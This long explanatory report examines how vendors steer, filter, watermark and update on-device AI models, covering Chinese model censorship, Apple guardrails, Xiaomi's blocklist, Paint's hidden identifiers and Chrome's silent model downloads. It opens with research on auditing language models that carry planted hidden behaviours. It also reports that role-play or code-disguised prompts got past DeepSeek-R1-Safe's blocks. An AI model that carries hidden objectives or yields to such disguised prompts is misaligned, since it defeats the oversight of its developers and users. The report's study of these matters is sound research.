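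Newer methods have achieved much higher scores under easier conditions. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that adjusts a small part of the model's weights, and it worked on all seven models tested. The researchers chose these seven from 13 AuditBench models because each showed its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an ordinary model did. The perfect score therefore applies to behaviours that appear often when triggered.

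*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which the researchers had planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. They located the internal activity associated with each objective, and suppressing it completely removed the planted behaviour from the answers. But they compared answers to prompts they already knew would trigger the behaviour with answers to prompts that would not. An auditor examining a vendor's model would first have to find such prompts.

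## What local models refuse, filter and mark

A vendor can steer users without hiding a function in a model or receiving any data. Steering takes four forms. Training can make the model refuse certain requests or slant its answers. Filters can check a request before it reaches the model, or the answer afterwards. Suggestions can lead users towards certain words or opinions. Finally, the software can mark the output so that someone can recognise it later.

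When a user copies a model's file to another program, the old program's filters and marks don't come with it, but trained refusals do because they are stored in the weights.

### Refusals and slanted answers in the weights

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it many examples of unwanted requests paired with the replies they want, until its weights favour such replies. The best-documented political case is Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. DeepSeek's own app deletes some answers on forbidden topics after they start to appear on screen. People who run the company's R1 model on their own computers avoid that filter, but the model still tends to refuse questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

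The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When researchers reach a model through a company's servers, some refusals may come from filters there. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation avoided such filters by running downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models itself. These copies repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did. The center belongs to a government that is China's rival, and the ratio depends on which narratives it chose to test, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test on the same weights.

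Chinese regulation gives developers a reason to train models both to refuse questions and to slant answers. Under requirements issued in 2024, developers had to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse 95 per cent of them. They also had to keep a second set of at least 500 questions, including some on China's political system and history, and the model could refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. A developer therefore couldn't comply by making the model refuse everything about China, and had to train it to give acceptable answers instead. A national standard later replaced these requirements. In a note to its translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

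Huawei went further with DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 retrained to meet the content rules. The company reported that the model blocked nearly all ordinary attempts to get harmful or politically sensitive content, but only about 40 per cent of attempts disguised as role play or in code. According to App Developer Magazine's *Huawei improves censoring with co-developed DeepSeek model*, Huawei also stressed that the changes hardly affected speed or accuracy. If so, users would notice no general loss of quality that might hint at the retraining.

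A slanted answer is harder to notice than a refusal. It may look like any other answer, and someone asking about an unfamiliar event has no easy way to recognise it. Open weights partly remedy this, because other companies can retrain the model. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained R1 on some 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and published the new weights.

### Apple's filters

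Apple also trains its local model to refuse some requests, but it puts separate filters, called guardrails, around the model. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple session for app developers, explains that these guardrails check both the model's input and its output.

In July 2025 a developer using the name BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of filter files from Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. The files contained separate rules for different features. Some rules rejected a text, while others removed or replaced a phrase. A rule could specify an exact phrase or a pattern that also caught variations in capitalization or spacing. Many entries were slurs, but one list rejected the names of politicians, including Boris Johnson, Justin Trudeau and Keir Starmer. A company might use such a rule to keep its software from inventing statements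 about a prime minister, but the rule can also block accurate ones.

Apple had earlier relied partly on instructions in plain English. In 2024 people found built-in prompts on Macs, including one for an image safety filter that listed unsafe categories. Willison (2024), in *6th August 2024*, expected people to trick that filter easily. A fixed list is harder to override by prompting, but it can't take account of context.

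App developers have complained about the results. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, an August 2026 post by a developer on Apple's developer forum, reports that the guardrail blocked questions about Judd Trump, a snooker player. The post does not establish which rule was responsible. A more permissive setting worked for plain text but did not cover the structured output the developer's app needed, such as a player's card with a name and a number.

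In another forum thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer called the guardrails censorship and asked for error messages that would at least identify the offending content. A respondent apologised for false positives and recommended the permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news, but warned that the model might still refuse. So the refusals in the weights remain even with the filter off. The app's developer chooses the setting, and the phone's owner sees only that the app can summarise one article and not another.

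### The Chinese version of Apple Intelligence

Apple's plans for China show how a vendor could apply one country's rules to a model it uses elsewhere. In February 2025 Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Alibaba would act as a "censorship layer" over Apple's own on-device models. According to Neowin's *Apple Intelligence in China to get a taste of censorship, says report*, the government would be able to ask for changes through Alibaba. AppleInsider's *Alibaba to manipulate Apple Intelligence output in China for censorship* adds that Apple Intelligence would switch off when new filter rules were available and stay off until the user installed them.

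The plan seems to have changed since. China's internet regulator registered Apple's on-device service in July 2026, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Archive for July 17, 2026* (mjtsai, 2026). In August, The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*, also citing Reuters, reported that Apple had trained a separate model for the country with Alibaba's support. But TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described the models as Alibaba's and gave December as the planned launch date.

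The disagreement matters for how the steering would work. If Apple put a filter over its worldwide model, researchers could compare the same weights with and without it. If Apple used a model trained for China, some of the limits may be in the weights, where researchers couldn't read them as a list. Using Alibaba's Qwen models would pose the same problem, since 9to5Mac describes Qwen3 as censoring its output in line with government directives, though it gives no measurements.

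### The blocklist on Xiaomi phones

In September 2021 Lithuania's National Cyber Security Centre published an analysis of three Chinese phones sold in Europe. On one, the Xiaomi Mi 10T 5G, it found that several of the manufacturer's apps, including the browser, regularly downloaded a list of banned terms. The list then had 449 entries in Chinese, including phrases meaning "Free Tibet" and "democracy movement". The software could block content that matched the list. Xiaomi had switched this function off for the European Union, but the centre concluded that the company could switch it on remotely at any time. Lithuania's deputy defence minister advised people not to buy Chinese phones and to get rid of any they had.

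Xiaomi replied that its phones did not censor users' communications, and that it had never restricted searches, calls, web browsing or other companies' messaging apps. It later said the software managed advertisements, to shield users from pornography and from references that might offend them. The name of the downloaded file, which contains "Ad" and "Blacklist", supports this. An advertising filter could well include political phrases, since a company operating in China has strong reasons not to show an advertisement that mentions Taiwanese independence.

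Germany's Federal Office for Information Security then examined a Xiaomi phone for several months. In January 2022 it announced that it had found no anomalies that called for further investigation or other measures. This is compatible with the Lithuanian centre's finding, although many people took it as a refutation. The centre had described a function that was switched off in Europe, so testing how a European phone behaves would not show it blocking anything. The German office published too little about its method to show whether it had also examined the inactive code.

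Xiaomi's phones had software that could block content by political keywords, and the company controlled both the keyword list and whether the blocking was turned on. But neither agency showed that the software had blocked anything on a European phone.

### Suggestions that change what users write

Suggestions leave users free to write what they like, so their influence is harder to measure than that of a refusal. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that suggested continuations of their text. The researchers had configured the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Afterwards the participants answered a survey about their own views, and 500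 other people judged the opinions expressed in the posts.

Participants with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side in their posts. Their survey answers also moved towards its position, though by less. Convenience could explain the shift in the posts, because accepting a finished sentence takes less effort than writing one, but participants answered the survey without the assistant.

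A group led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, which included Jakesch, tested this further in two experiments with 2,582 participants and other topics, such as standardised testing in schools. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. The effect was stronger than when people read similar arguments as fixed text, so exposure to the arguments explains only part of it. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased. Warning them beforehand or telling them afterwards did not remove the effect, which suggests that a label in the settings may not be enough.

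These experiments are good evidence that biased suggestions can shift opinions in the short term, but weaker evidence about the effect of phone keyboards. The participants wrote on a set topic for a few minutes and answered the survey straight afterwards. People mostly use a phone keyboard for everyday messages, such as ones about dinner or a late train, but they use it for years, so the long-term effect could be smaller or larger than the one measured.

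A suggestion can steer people even if nobody intends it to. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people in India and the United States write short essays with or without an AI assistant, and found that the assistant made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. When someone typed the S of Shah Rukh Khan, an Indian actor, the assistant might suggest Scarlett Johansson. Vendors also restrict suggestions deliberately. In 2018 Google stopped Gmail's writing suggestions from offering gendered pronouns, after the software had suggested a male pronoun for an investor. That feature ran on Google's servers, but a vendor can apply the same restriction to a phone's keyboard.

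Summaries also affect what people read. The Decoder reported on a study by AI Forensics, which used Apple Intelligence to produce 8,000 summaries of stories that differed in the main character's ethnicity. The summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53 per cent of white characters, 64 per cent of Black, 86 per cent of Hispanic and 89 per cent of Asian ones. Nobody has suggested that Apple intended this, but phones summarise notifications automatically, so the slant reaches every owner who leaves the feature on.

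### The identifier in Microsoft's local images

In August 2026 the software engineer Xusheng Li reverse-engineered recent versions of Paint and Photos, two programs that come with Windows. Paint can create pictures locally on Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI processor. Li found that these pictures still contain an identifier issued by Microsoft's servers (*Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, 2026).

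Before the local model starts, Paint sends the user's prompt and chosen style to Microsoft for moderation. According to CyberInsider's account of Li's findings, the server returns a revised prompt, a request number, and a 16-byte watermark identifier. The PC then makes the picture, and Paint hides the identifier in it by making small changes to the pixels. The hidden message is 18 bytes long and consists of a fixed byte, the identifier, and a final byte that helps detect reading errors. If the marking fails, Paint reports an error instead of delivering the picture. Photos has a similar mechanism but still delivers the picture if the marking fails, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* explains.

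Paint also attaches a signed record of the picture's origin to the file, using an industry standard called C2PA. The record contains the same identifier and names InvisMark as the watermarking algorithm. Many websites strip such records, and a screenshot never has one, but the watermark in the pixels can remain in both cases.

*InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft method of the same name that recovers more than 97 per cent of the hidden bits after various changes to a picture. An identifier is useful only if every bit is right. At exactly 97 per cent, and with independent errors, the chance of reading all 128 bits of a 16-byte identifier correctly is 0.97¹²⁸, or about 2 per cent. Writing each bit three times and taking the majority raises the chance to 71 per cent. Paint requires at least three copies of each bit, and *InvisMark* reports fitting in 256 bits, which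 leaves room for an identifier and error correction.

Microsoft discloses part of this. Its support page for the Copilot+ features says that users must sign in and be online, that Microsoft's servers filter prompts, and that Microsoft collects device and user identifiers with the prompts to prevent abuse but does not store the pictures. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* says that all of Paint's AI features add a C2PA record. Neither page mentions an identifier in the pixels. Microsoft's release notes describe a visible watermark in Photos, a Copilot logo, as optional and off by default. A user who chooses "Never" for that watermark could reasonably believe that the picture has no watermark at all.

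Li's evidence does not establish the claim in Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* that the mark allows someone to trace a picture to an individual user. Each picture gets a new identifier, so a stranger who finds two pictures can't tell from their marks that the same person made them. But Microsoft issues each identifier in reply to a request that arrives with the user's account and device identifiers. If Microsoft records which identifier it sent in reply to which request, it can look up the user, and a court could order it to do so. Li could not see whether such a record exists. *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, a comparison of several vendors, found no public statement from Microsoft on the matter by 30 August.

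The same comparison notes that each moderation request from Paint includes the number of the previous one, so the server can connect the requests in a session. It also reports that Paint uploads the finished picture to obtain the signature for its C2PA record. So the prompt, and apparently the picture, leave the computer even though Paint generates the picture on the local processor.

### Reasons for limits on local models

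Some limits prevent serious harm. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, found more than 20,000 AI-generated pictures posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 illegal. The charity warned that offenders could download the software and produce such pictures offline, where nobody would detect them. A vendor that ships an image generator with every PC has good reason to make it refuse to produce them.

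Fraud is a similar case. A scammer with a local model can write convincing messages in any language at no cost per message, and no company sees the requests. Refusals won't stop an organised group, which can remove them by retraining an open model, but they make fraud harder for someone who uses whatever model came with the phone. The main weakness of limits in local software is that they restrain ordinary users more reliably than determined offenders.

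Marks help people who never use the software, such as a voter who sees a fabricated photo of a candidate. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. But Tom's Hardware and *Models on Device* both point out that the law does not require a different identifier for every picture. The same mark in every picture would be enough to show that AI made it. According to *Models on Device*, Apple adds an invisible mark to photos edited with its AI, users can't switch it off, and no public document shows a server issuing an identifier for each edit.

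An individual identifier could help an investigator find out who made an illegal picture, or help a company close the accounts of people who repeatedly break its rules. But it could also expose someone who made a caricature of a president. Knowing that a picture is artificial is useful even if nobody can find its maker, so that benefit doesn't justify adding an individual identifier.

### Safety rules and covert steering

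Three questions help determine whether a limit is a safety rule: does the vendor disclose it, does the vendor apply it uniformly, and can users refuse it or replace the model? Outsiders can at least partly check the answers. The limit's purpose is a less useful test, because a vendor can describe almost any limit as protection.

A vendor can disclose a filter's categories without publishing every entry. A complete list of the phrases a fraud filter looks for would help scammers avoid them. Apple publishes categories in a safety taxonomy, which has 12 main categories and 51 subcategories according to Learn Prompting's *Apple's Ethical AI*. But people could not have learned from a heading such as hate speech that a filter also rejected Keir Starmer's name. A notice naming the category at each refusal would let users recognise mistakes and would reveal little to scammers. It would not help against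 slanted answers or suggestions, because these involve no refusal.

Applying the same rules everywhere makes it harder to single people out, but national laws differ, and a rule is not covert merely because it applies in one country. The problem is that the software may decide which country's rules apply to a person. Fortune (2015) quoted a user who complained that Apple's news app hid articles already stored on a phone bought in the United States, because the phone had picked up a Chinese signal before the user entered China. Xiaomi's list was also on European phones, although the company had switched it off there. A regional setting protects owners less than leaving the software out, because whoever controls the setting can change it without the owner's help.

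The power to refuse or replace a model is the best protection against undisclosed slants, because users can switch without having to prove the slant exists. People who distrust R1 can run Perplexity's version or a model from another country on the same computer, and those who distrust Paint's marks can use a different image generator. Replacing a model is harder on a phone, where another app can offer its own model but usually can't take over from the one that summarises notifications or supports the system's writing tools.

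Letting users switch off some limits would defeat their purpose. A refusal to create abuse images would protect nobody if users could turn it off, and a provenance mark that any forger can leave out is of little use to voters. There is no comparable reason to make a blocklist of political phrases compulsory on an adult's own phone. When a vendor does make a limit compulsory, it matters more that the vendor discloses it and applies it uniformly, because users can't opt out. By that standard, Microsoft's refusal to draw abuse images is easy to defend, but its hidden identifier isn't, because users can't switch it off and the support pages for Paint don't mention it.

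## How models are delivered, updated and inspected

A researcher's findings about one version of a detector or filter may no longer apply after the vendor's next update.

### The path of an update

The vendor first trains the new model's weights, converts them into a format the device can run, and tests the result. It may also build several variants. Chrome, for example, has versions of Gemini Nano with about 4 billion and about 2 billion weights, and it chooses between them by measuring the speed of the computer's graphics processor, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025).

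The vendor then signs the package. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, combines the hash with a private key that only the vendor should have, and includes the resulting signature with the file. Devices already hold the matching public key, which lets them check a signature but not create one.

Vendors often release an update in stages. They send it to a small share of users, watch for crashes and complaints, and then widen the release. A server controls when the update becomes available to each device.

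An eligible device downloads the package, usually in the background. Chrome continues the download if the user closes the tab that started it, and resumes it after a restart if the user reopens the browser within 30 days. The device then hashes the package and checks the hash against the signature. If the file has changed in transit, the check fails and the device should reject the package.

Finally, the software activates the new model. Chrome keeps using the old one until the new one is ready, then switches without a restart. A request running at that moment may fail, but otherwise the user sees no sign of the change.

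*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) found that models reach Apple devices by three routes. Some are part of the operating system and change only when it does. Others arrive separately, through a mechanism that can send different variants to different devices for comparison. The device downloads the rest on demand. Only the first route necessarily involves a new system version that the owner can see in Settings.

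### What an update can change

A detector's behavior depends on more than its weights. A vendor could change any of the following without altering the feature's name or appearance.

| Part | Possible effect of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights | The model responds to different messages or pictures |
| Hash list | The scanner looks for different images |
| Match threshold | The system acts more or less often on the same scores |
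| Filter rules | The software rejects or replaces different phrases |
| Built-in instructions | The model receives different directions before the user's text |
| Configuration flags | A dormant function starts working for some or all users |
| Reporting code | A result that stayed on the device goes to someone else |

Apple's text-message filter for US English shows how small such a change can be. Agyemang and colleagues found its threshold in a file separate from the model. The filter classifies a message as promotional if it scores at least 0.85, and otherwise as transactional, the class for messages such as delivery notices. If Apple lowered the threshold to 0.75, a message with a score of 0.80 would become promotional instead of transactional, with no change to the model.

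Chrome can also add small sets of extra weights to Gemini Nano to specialise it for a task such as proofreading. It checks for a new base model when the browser starts and for new extra weights every day. The base model's version number therefore doesn't fully identify what is running, and users can find that number only on an internal diagnostics page.

New reporting code usually requires an update to the app or operating system. But the vendor can include the code in one update and activate it months later with a configuration flag. Xiaomi's keyword blocking was installed but switched off in Europe, and could have been activated this way.

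### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the vendor's private key approved exactly this file. Checking it stops a stranger on a café's wireless network from replacing a model during the download, even if the connection is unencrypted. Chrome fetched a control file for its local model over such a connection and relied on the signature inside the package, according to That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a report by the computer scientist Alexander Hanff.

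The signature does not show what the file does. A vendor can sign a model that recognises scams or one that recognises protest posters, and both will pass the same check. An intruder who controls the signing system can also produce valid signatures, as can a vendor acting under a court order.

A signature also does not prove that other people received the same file, because the vendor can sign one model for the public and another for a single user. If the vendor sent a special model to 1,000 of its one billion users, and 10,000 randomly chosen volunteers compared the hashes of their files, the chance that even one volunteer had the special model would be about 1 per cent. A volunteer who did find an unusual file would still have to rule out a staged release, a regional variant or a version for different hardware. A public log of released versions could make targeted models easier to detect.

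Devices may also check a file only once. Apple seals the part of the storage that contains the operating system and verifies the seal when the device starts. This check covers models stored there, but not models downloaded on demand. On a test device, Agyemang and colleagues found no further check of a model's weights when software loaded them. The missing check matters mainly for defence against intruders, since Apple can sign any model it chooses.

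### SafetyCore on Android

In February 2025 many Android users noticed Android System SafetyCore, an app they had not installed. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that Google had introduced it in October 2024 for phones with Android 9 or later and at least 2 GB of memory. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* reported that it had more than a billion installations and an average rating of 2.4 stars. The app had no screen of its own and no settings.

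SafetyCore provides models that other apps can use to classify content. At first only Google's messaging app used it, to blur nude pictures and ask users to confirm before sending one. Google planned to leave this function off for adults and on for minors. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* states that the service works only when an app requests a classification, and that it sends neither the content nor the results to Google's servers. The page also refers to public logs for checking claims about the package.

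The developers of GrapheneOS, an independent, security-focused version of Android, rejected the alarm over SafetyCore. In a statement of 8 February, quoted on the Rossmann Group's wiki, they wrote that the app did not provide client-side scanning "used to report things to Google or anyone else". They added that classifying spam or scams locally is different from detecting illegal content and reporting it, and that SafetyCore was "not usable for" the latter. They also regretted that Google had published neither the source code nor the models.

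GrapheneOS and Google both denied that SafetyCore performs client-side scanning. GrapheneOS had no commercial reason to defend Google, so its assessment deserves some weight. Both were using the term for systems that report what they find to someone other than the user. Under the broader definition used here, SafetyCore does scan, because Google chose what the model looks for, but the result goes to the user.

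"Not usable for it" is too strong, however. SafetyCore returns its result to the app that requested it, and Kaspersky points out that how the result is used depends on the app. A messaging app could blur the picture or report the sender, and reporting the sender wouldn't break Google's promise about its own servers. A nudity classifier could help enforce a rule against nude pictures in general, although it couldn't recognise copies of listed abuse images.

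Owners could not refuse SafetyCore before it was installed, but they could see it in the list of installed apps and remove it like any other. Kaspersky warned that Google might reinstall it with a later update. It attributed the app's poor ratings mainly to the unannounced installation, and found no reports of privacy problems with the app itself.

### Enhanced Visual Search on Apple devices

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, introduced with iOS 18 and macOS Sequoia in 2024, sent data off the device. The feature lets people find photos by searching for a landmark such as the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the photos have no location data. The developer Jeff Johnson discovered in December that the feature was already on, according to *Privacy of Photos.app’s Enhanced Visual Search* (2025). The cryptographer Matthew Green complained that the setting had appeared over the holidays and sent "data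 about my private photos to Apple", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Photos’ ‘Enhanced Visual Search’ Matches Possible Landmarks Remotely*.

Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* and a longer technical article describe how the company protects landmark lookups. A model on the phone first decides whether part of a photo may show a landmark. If so, the phone turns that part into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its visual features. The phone encrypts the embedding and sends it to Apple, which compares it with a landmark index too large for a phone.

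Apple uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, to make the comparison without decrypting the embedding. A toy version works with ordinary addition. The phone hides the number 7 by adding a secret 100, and sends 107. The server multiplies this by 3 and returns 321. The phone subtracts 300 (3 × 100) and gets 21, the right answer for 3 × 7, without revealing the 7 to the server. Apple's scheme is far harder to break, but it divides the work in the same way. Only the phone can decrypt the result, which it uses to label the photo for later searches.

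The encryption leaves one clue. To save computing power, the phone also tells the server which section of the index to search, and that section could hint at what the photo shows. The phone therefore mixes fake requests with real ones, and a relay run by another company hides its internet address from Apple. Apple gives the strength of this protection in terms of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn. For any set S of things the server might see, and two possible versions A and B of a user's photo library, the limit has the form

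Pr[S | A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[S | B] + δ

with ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Since e^0.8 is about 2.2, no pattern of requests can be much more than twice as likely with one library as with the other, apart from a tiny allowance. An observer who started with even odds between A and B could end up about 69 per cent sure. That is a meaningful limit, though not zero knowledge, and it depends on the relay company and Apple not combining their records.

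If Apple built the system as described, it learns almost nothing about anyone's photos. In this respect, the design is nearly the opposite of Apple's 2021 plan for matching photos. Green's objection still has merit, because a user who had never heard of the feature could not judge the encryption and had not agreed to rely on it. People could see the setting and turn it off, but by then the phone might already have sent requests about their photos. Apple says it does not store these requests after returning the results.

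### Gemini Nano in Chrome

In the dispute about Chrome, Hanff reported in May 2026 that the browser had downloaded Gemini Nano, a file of about 4 GB, onto a Mac without asking. The evidence was unusually precise because macOS keeps its own log of file changes. Hanff had created a fresh Chrome profile on 23 April for an automated check of 100 websites, and nobody had typed or clicked in it. Chrome created a folder for the model at 16:38:54 on 24 April, and the finished file was in place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. During that time, Chrome also registered four smaller models that help to filter text and direct requests.

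Hanff attributed the download to a configuration flag for background downloads. The same flag controlled whether the settings for local AI appeared, so Hanff concluded that the installation could begin before users had a way to refuse it. According to Google's documentation, a web page can also start the download by calling one of Chrome's AI functions. Hanff's automated check was loading web pages at the time, so one of them may have started it. The log shows that no person asked for the model, but not what started the download.

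A journalist then checked three computers for the Engadget article *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* and found the file on one Mac, but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. The file appeared on the journalist's personal laptop shortly after an update to Chrome 148. When the journalist deleted the file's folder on the first Mac, the file returned within minutes.

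Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model powered scam detection and developer functions without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removed it when a computer ran low on resources. In February, Google had begun rolling out a switch that removes the model and stops further downloads, which Engadget noted Hanff had missed. But people can use the switch to remove the model only after it has been downloaded, and most would think that deleting the file by hand was enough to refuse it. Google's help page now warns that manual deletion does not prevent another download, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026). The page also says that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space for the download.

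The practice probably began before the controversy, since Chrome's local scam detection dates from May 2025 (9to5Google, 2026). Hanff argues that the silent download broke European privacy law, which generally requires a company to get consent before storing information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. This is one expert's legal opinion, and Google could argue that protecting users from scams is part of a browser's function.

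It is harder to establish what data leaves the computer. The settings in Chrome 147 described the models as running on the device "without sending your data to Google servers". In *Chrome*, heise online confirmed on an editorial computer that those words were missing from Chrome 148. That Privacy Guy suggested that the claim had been false, that the software was changing, or that Google's lawyers no longer wanted to defend the claim. heise online thought Google might be preparing to let websites use the model.

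The old wording was too broad to describe scam detection accurately. When Google introduced the feature, it said the local model extracts signals about a suspicious page, such as its apparent purpose, and Chrome sends them to Google's Safe Browsing service for a final verdict. This applies to users who have chosen Chrome's enhanced protection. The deleted phrase was the only assurance on that screen, and users got no explanation when Google removed it. The deletion is not evidence that Chrome uploads what people write with the local model.

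Chrome's most visible AI feature is the "AI Mode" button in the address bar. Hanff notes that it sends queries to Google's servers and doesn't use the local model. Someone who learns that Chrome has installed a local model could easily assume that these queries stay on the device.

### Traffic, settings and files

An outsider can record a device's network traffic to see which servers it contacts, when, and how much data it transfers. This would easily reveal a 4 GB download or an upload of hundreds of photos. Reading the data is harder because apps encrypt it and some accept only certificates chosen by their vendor, so a researcher may have to modify the app first.

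Monitoring a phone's network traffic can show that data left the device, but a week of finding nothing can't rule out a later transmission. The phone could record whether a picture matched in a single bit and send it days later among its usual statistics. The popular test of switching the phone to flight mode has the same weakness. If scam warnings still appear, the model runs locally, but the phone could report the results once it is back online.

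The settings show what the vendor has chosen to disclose and let users control. If their wording turns out to be wrong, it can support a complaint. But the settings can't show a function that has no switch, and SafetyCore had no settings page.

Files give stronger evidence about what a vendor installed. Anyone with a computer can look for them, and in February 2025 *Checking storage use* (Steiner, 2025) showed developers where to find Gemini Nano in a test version of Chrome. A file's date, size and hash can show when it arrived and whether two people have the same one. Hanff's log is convincing evidence of when a file arrived. But a file's name and hash don't show what the model does, and the software may never use the file.

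### Extracted weights

Researchers can learn more by extracting the model itself, as they did with NeuralHash. The largest measurement of how well apps protect their models is now several years old. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the device. Of these, 602 (41 per cent) did not encrypt their models. The researchers then ran some of the apps that did, and recovered models from 66 per cent of them.

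Encrypting a model on disk offers limited protection because the app has to decrypt it to use it. Apps also share models. Eighteen of the recovered models were used in 347 apps, many of which had bought them from the same suppliers, so a careful inspection of one model can benefit the users of many apps. A later project recovered models from apps and got 82.73 per cent of them to run, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025).

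Apple's built-in models are fairly open to inspection too. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and packages, including duplicates, from several versions of Apple's operating systems. At least 368 (32 per cent) contained readable weights. The true number is probably higher because the scan sampled only part of each file. However, a stricter test would have reduced the count of separate weight files from 281 to 238.

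A model can be hard to test accurately even when its weights are readable. The filter for US English receives text that another component has already turned into numbers, and the researchers could not find that component. They built a substitute, so their tests of this filter only approximate its behaviour on a phone. The filters for Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese have a different structure and accept ordinary text. Users in different regions can therefore have quite different models for the same feature.

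Vendors may soon close this source of evidence. *Amulet* (2025) describes trusted execution environments, which use hardware to stop the rest of the machine from reading their contents, as a mainstream way to protect models. Limited memory has been an obstacle, and many designs protect only part of a model. But in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) tested a newer chip design from Arm and measured a slowdown of at most 22 per cent, including for chat assistants. That may be small enough for vendors to hide whole models.

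### Behaviour under test

Researchers can also test a model without understanding its weights, by feeding it chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Agyemang and colleagues gave Apple's text-message classifiers ten phishing messages they had written, and the classifiers labelled eight or nine as transactional. Ten messages are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers did not observe where a phone would have put them. Still, the test gives good reason not to rely on this filter against fraud.

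Such tests show only how one version responds to the inputs tried, so they can't rule out a function with a rare trigger. The results also go out of date quickly if the vendor updates the model often. A website that tests Chrome's local model can't read the model's version automatically, so a researcher who runs the same questions for a month has to look up the version by hand or risk mixing results from two different models.

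### Technical and legal barriers

The files that change most easily are also among the hardest to get. Researchers can extract the built-in models from the complete copies of its operating systems that Apple distributes. Of the iPhone sources that Agyemang and colleagues used, only a jailbroken virtual device (one with Apple's restrictions removed) contained the models that arrive by the other two routes. Jailbreaking a phone weakens its security, so few owners would do it to check a filter.

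The weights also remain Apple's intellectual property. Agyemang and colleagues published their tools and measurements but not the models, so anyone repeating the work must obtain the same files independently. In the United States, the law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works has an exemption for good-faith security research, which the authorities must renew every three years. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a separate exemption for research into bias and similar problems in AI models. A researcher looking for political phrases in an encrypted filter could therefore have less certain legal protection than one looking for a way to break into the phone.

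Companies' own reporting programmes also focus on security. Apple confirmed a crash that Agyemang and colleagues had found in one of its models, but declined that report and two others because the problems did not cross a security boundary. The researchers did not submit the phishing result because it concerned how well the filter works.

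## Whether scanning expands beyond its first purpose

A vendor can change a detector with an update, but it may never choose to, and a government may never force it to. Critics of client-side scanning predict that a scanner that starts with child abuse images will eventually also look for terrorist propaganda, pirated films and, in some countries, political dissent. Earlier filtering systems, Apple's change of mind and recent laws in Britain and the European Union support some parts of this prediction much better than others.

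### The argument

Abelson and colleagues make the fullest case that scanning will expand beyond its first purpose. They argue that an update can point a scanner at new targets, that governments or vendors will want to do this, that a vendor already running a scanner will find it harder to refuse, and that people outside the company won't be able to see the change. The last claim isn't strictly necessary to the argument, because a scanner can expand in public view, but secrecy would explain why voters and courts might fail to stop the expansion.

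"Bugs in Our Pockets" argues that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." It predicts that sympathetic cases will come early. A court might order phones to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners might then sue to block infringing material. Scanning can also expand without searching for a new kind of material. It could spread from children's phones to adults' phones, from pictures to text, or from showing a warning to sending a report.

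The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explained in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) why one step can make the next more likely even if nobody changes their mind. Volokh's example was traffic cameras, which make wider surveillance cheap once a city has paid for them. Suppose a parliament thinks that searching phones for pirated films is worth $3 million. It will vote no if the scanner costs $10 million, but yes if phones already have a scanner for abuse images and adding films costs only $1 million. Someone who supports scanning for abuse images but strongly opposes scanning for films therefore has a reason to vote against both.

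A small risk can also add up. Let q be the chance that one government forces an expansion in one year. If the years and governments are independent, the chance of at least one expansion in n such government-years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

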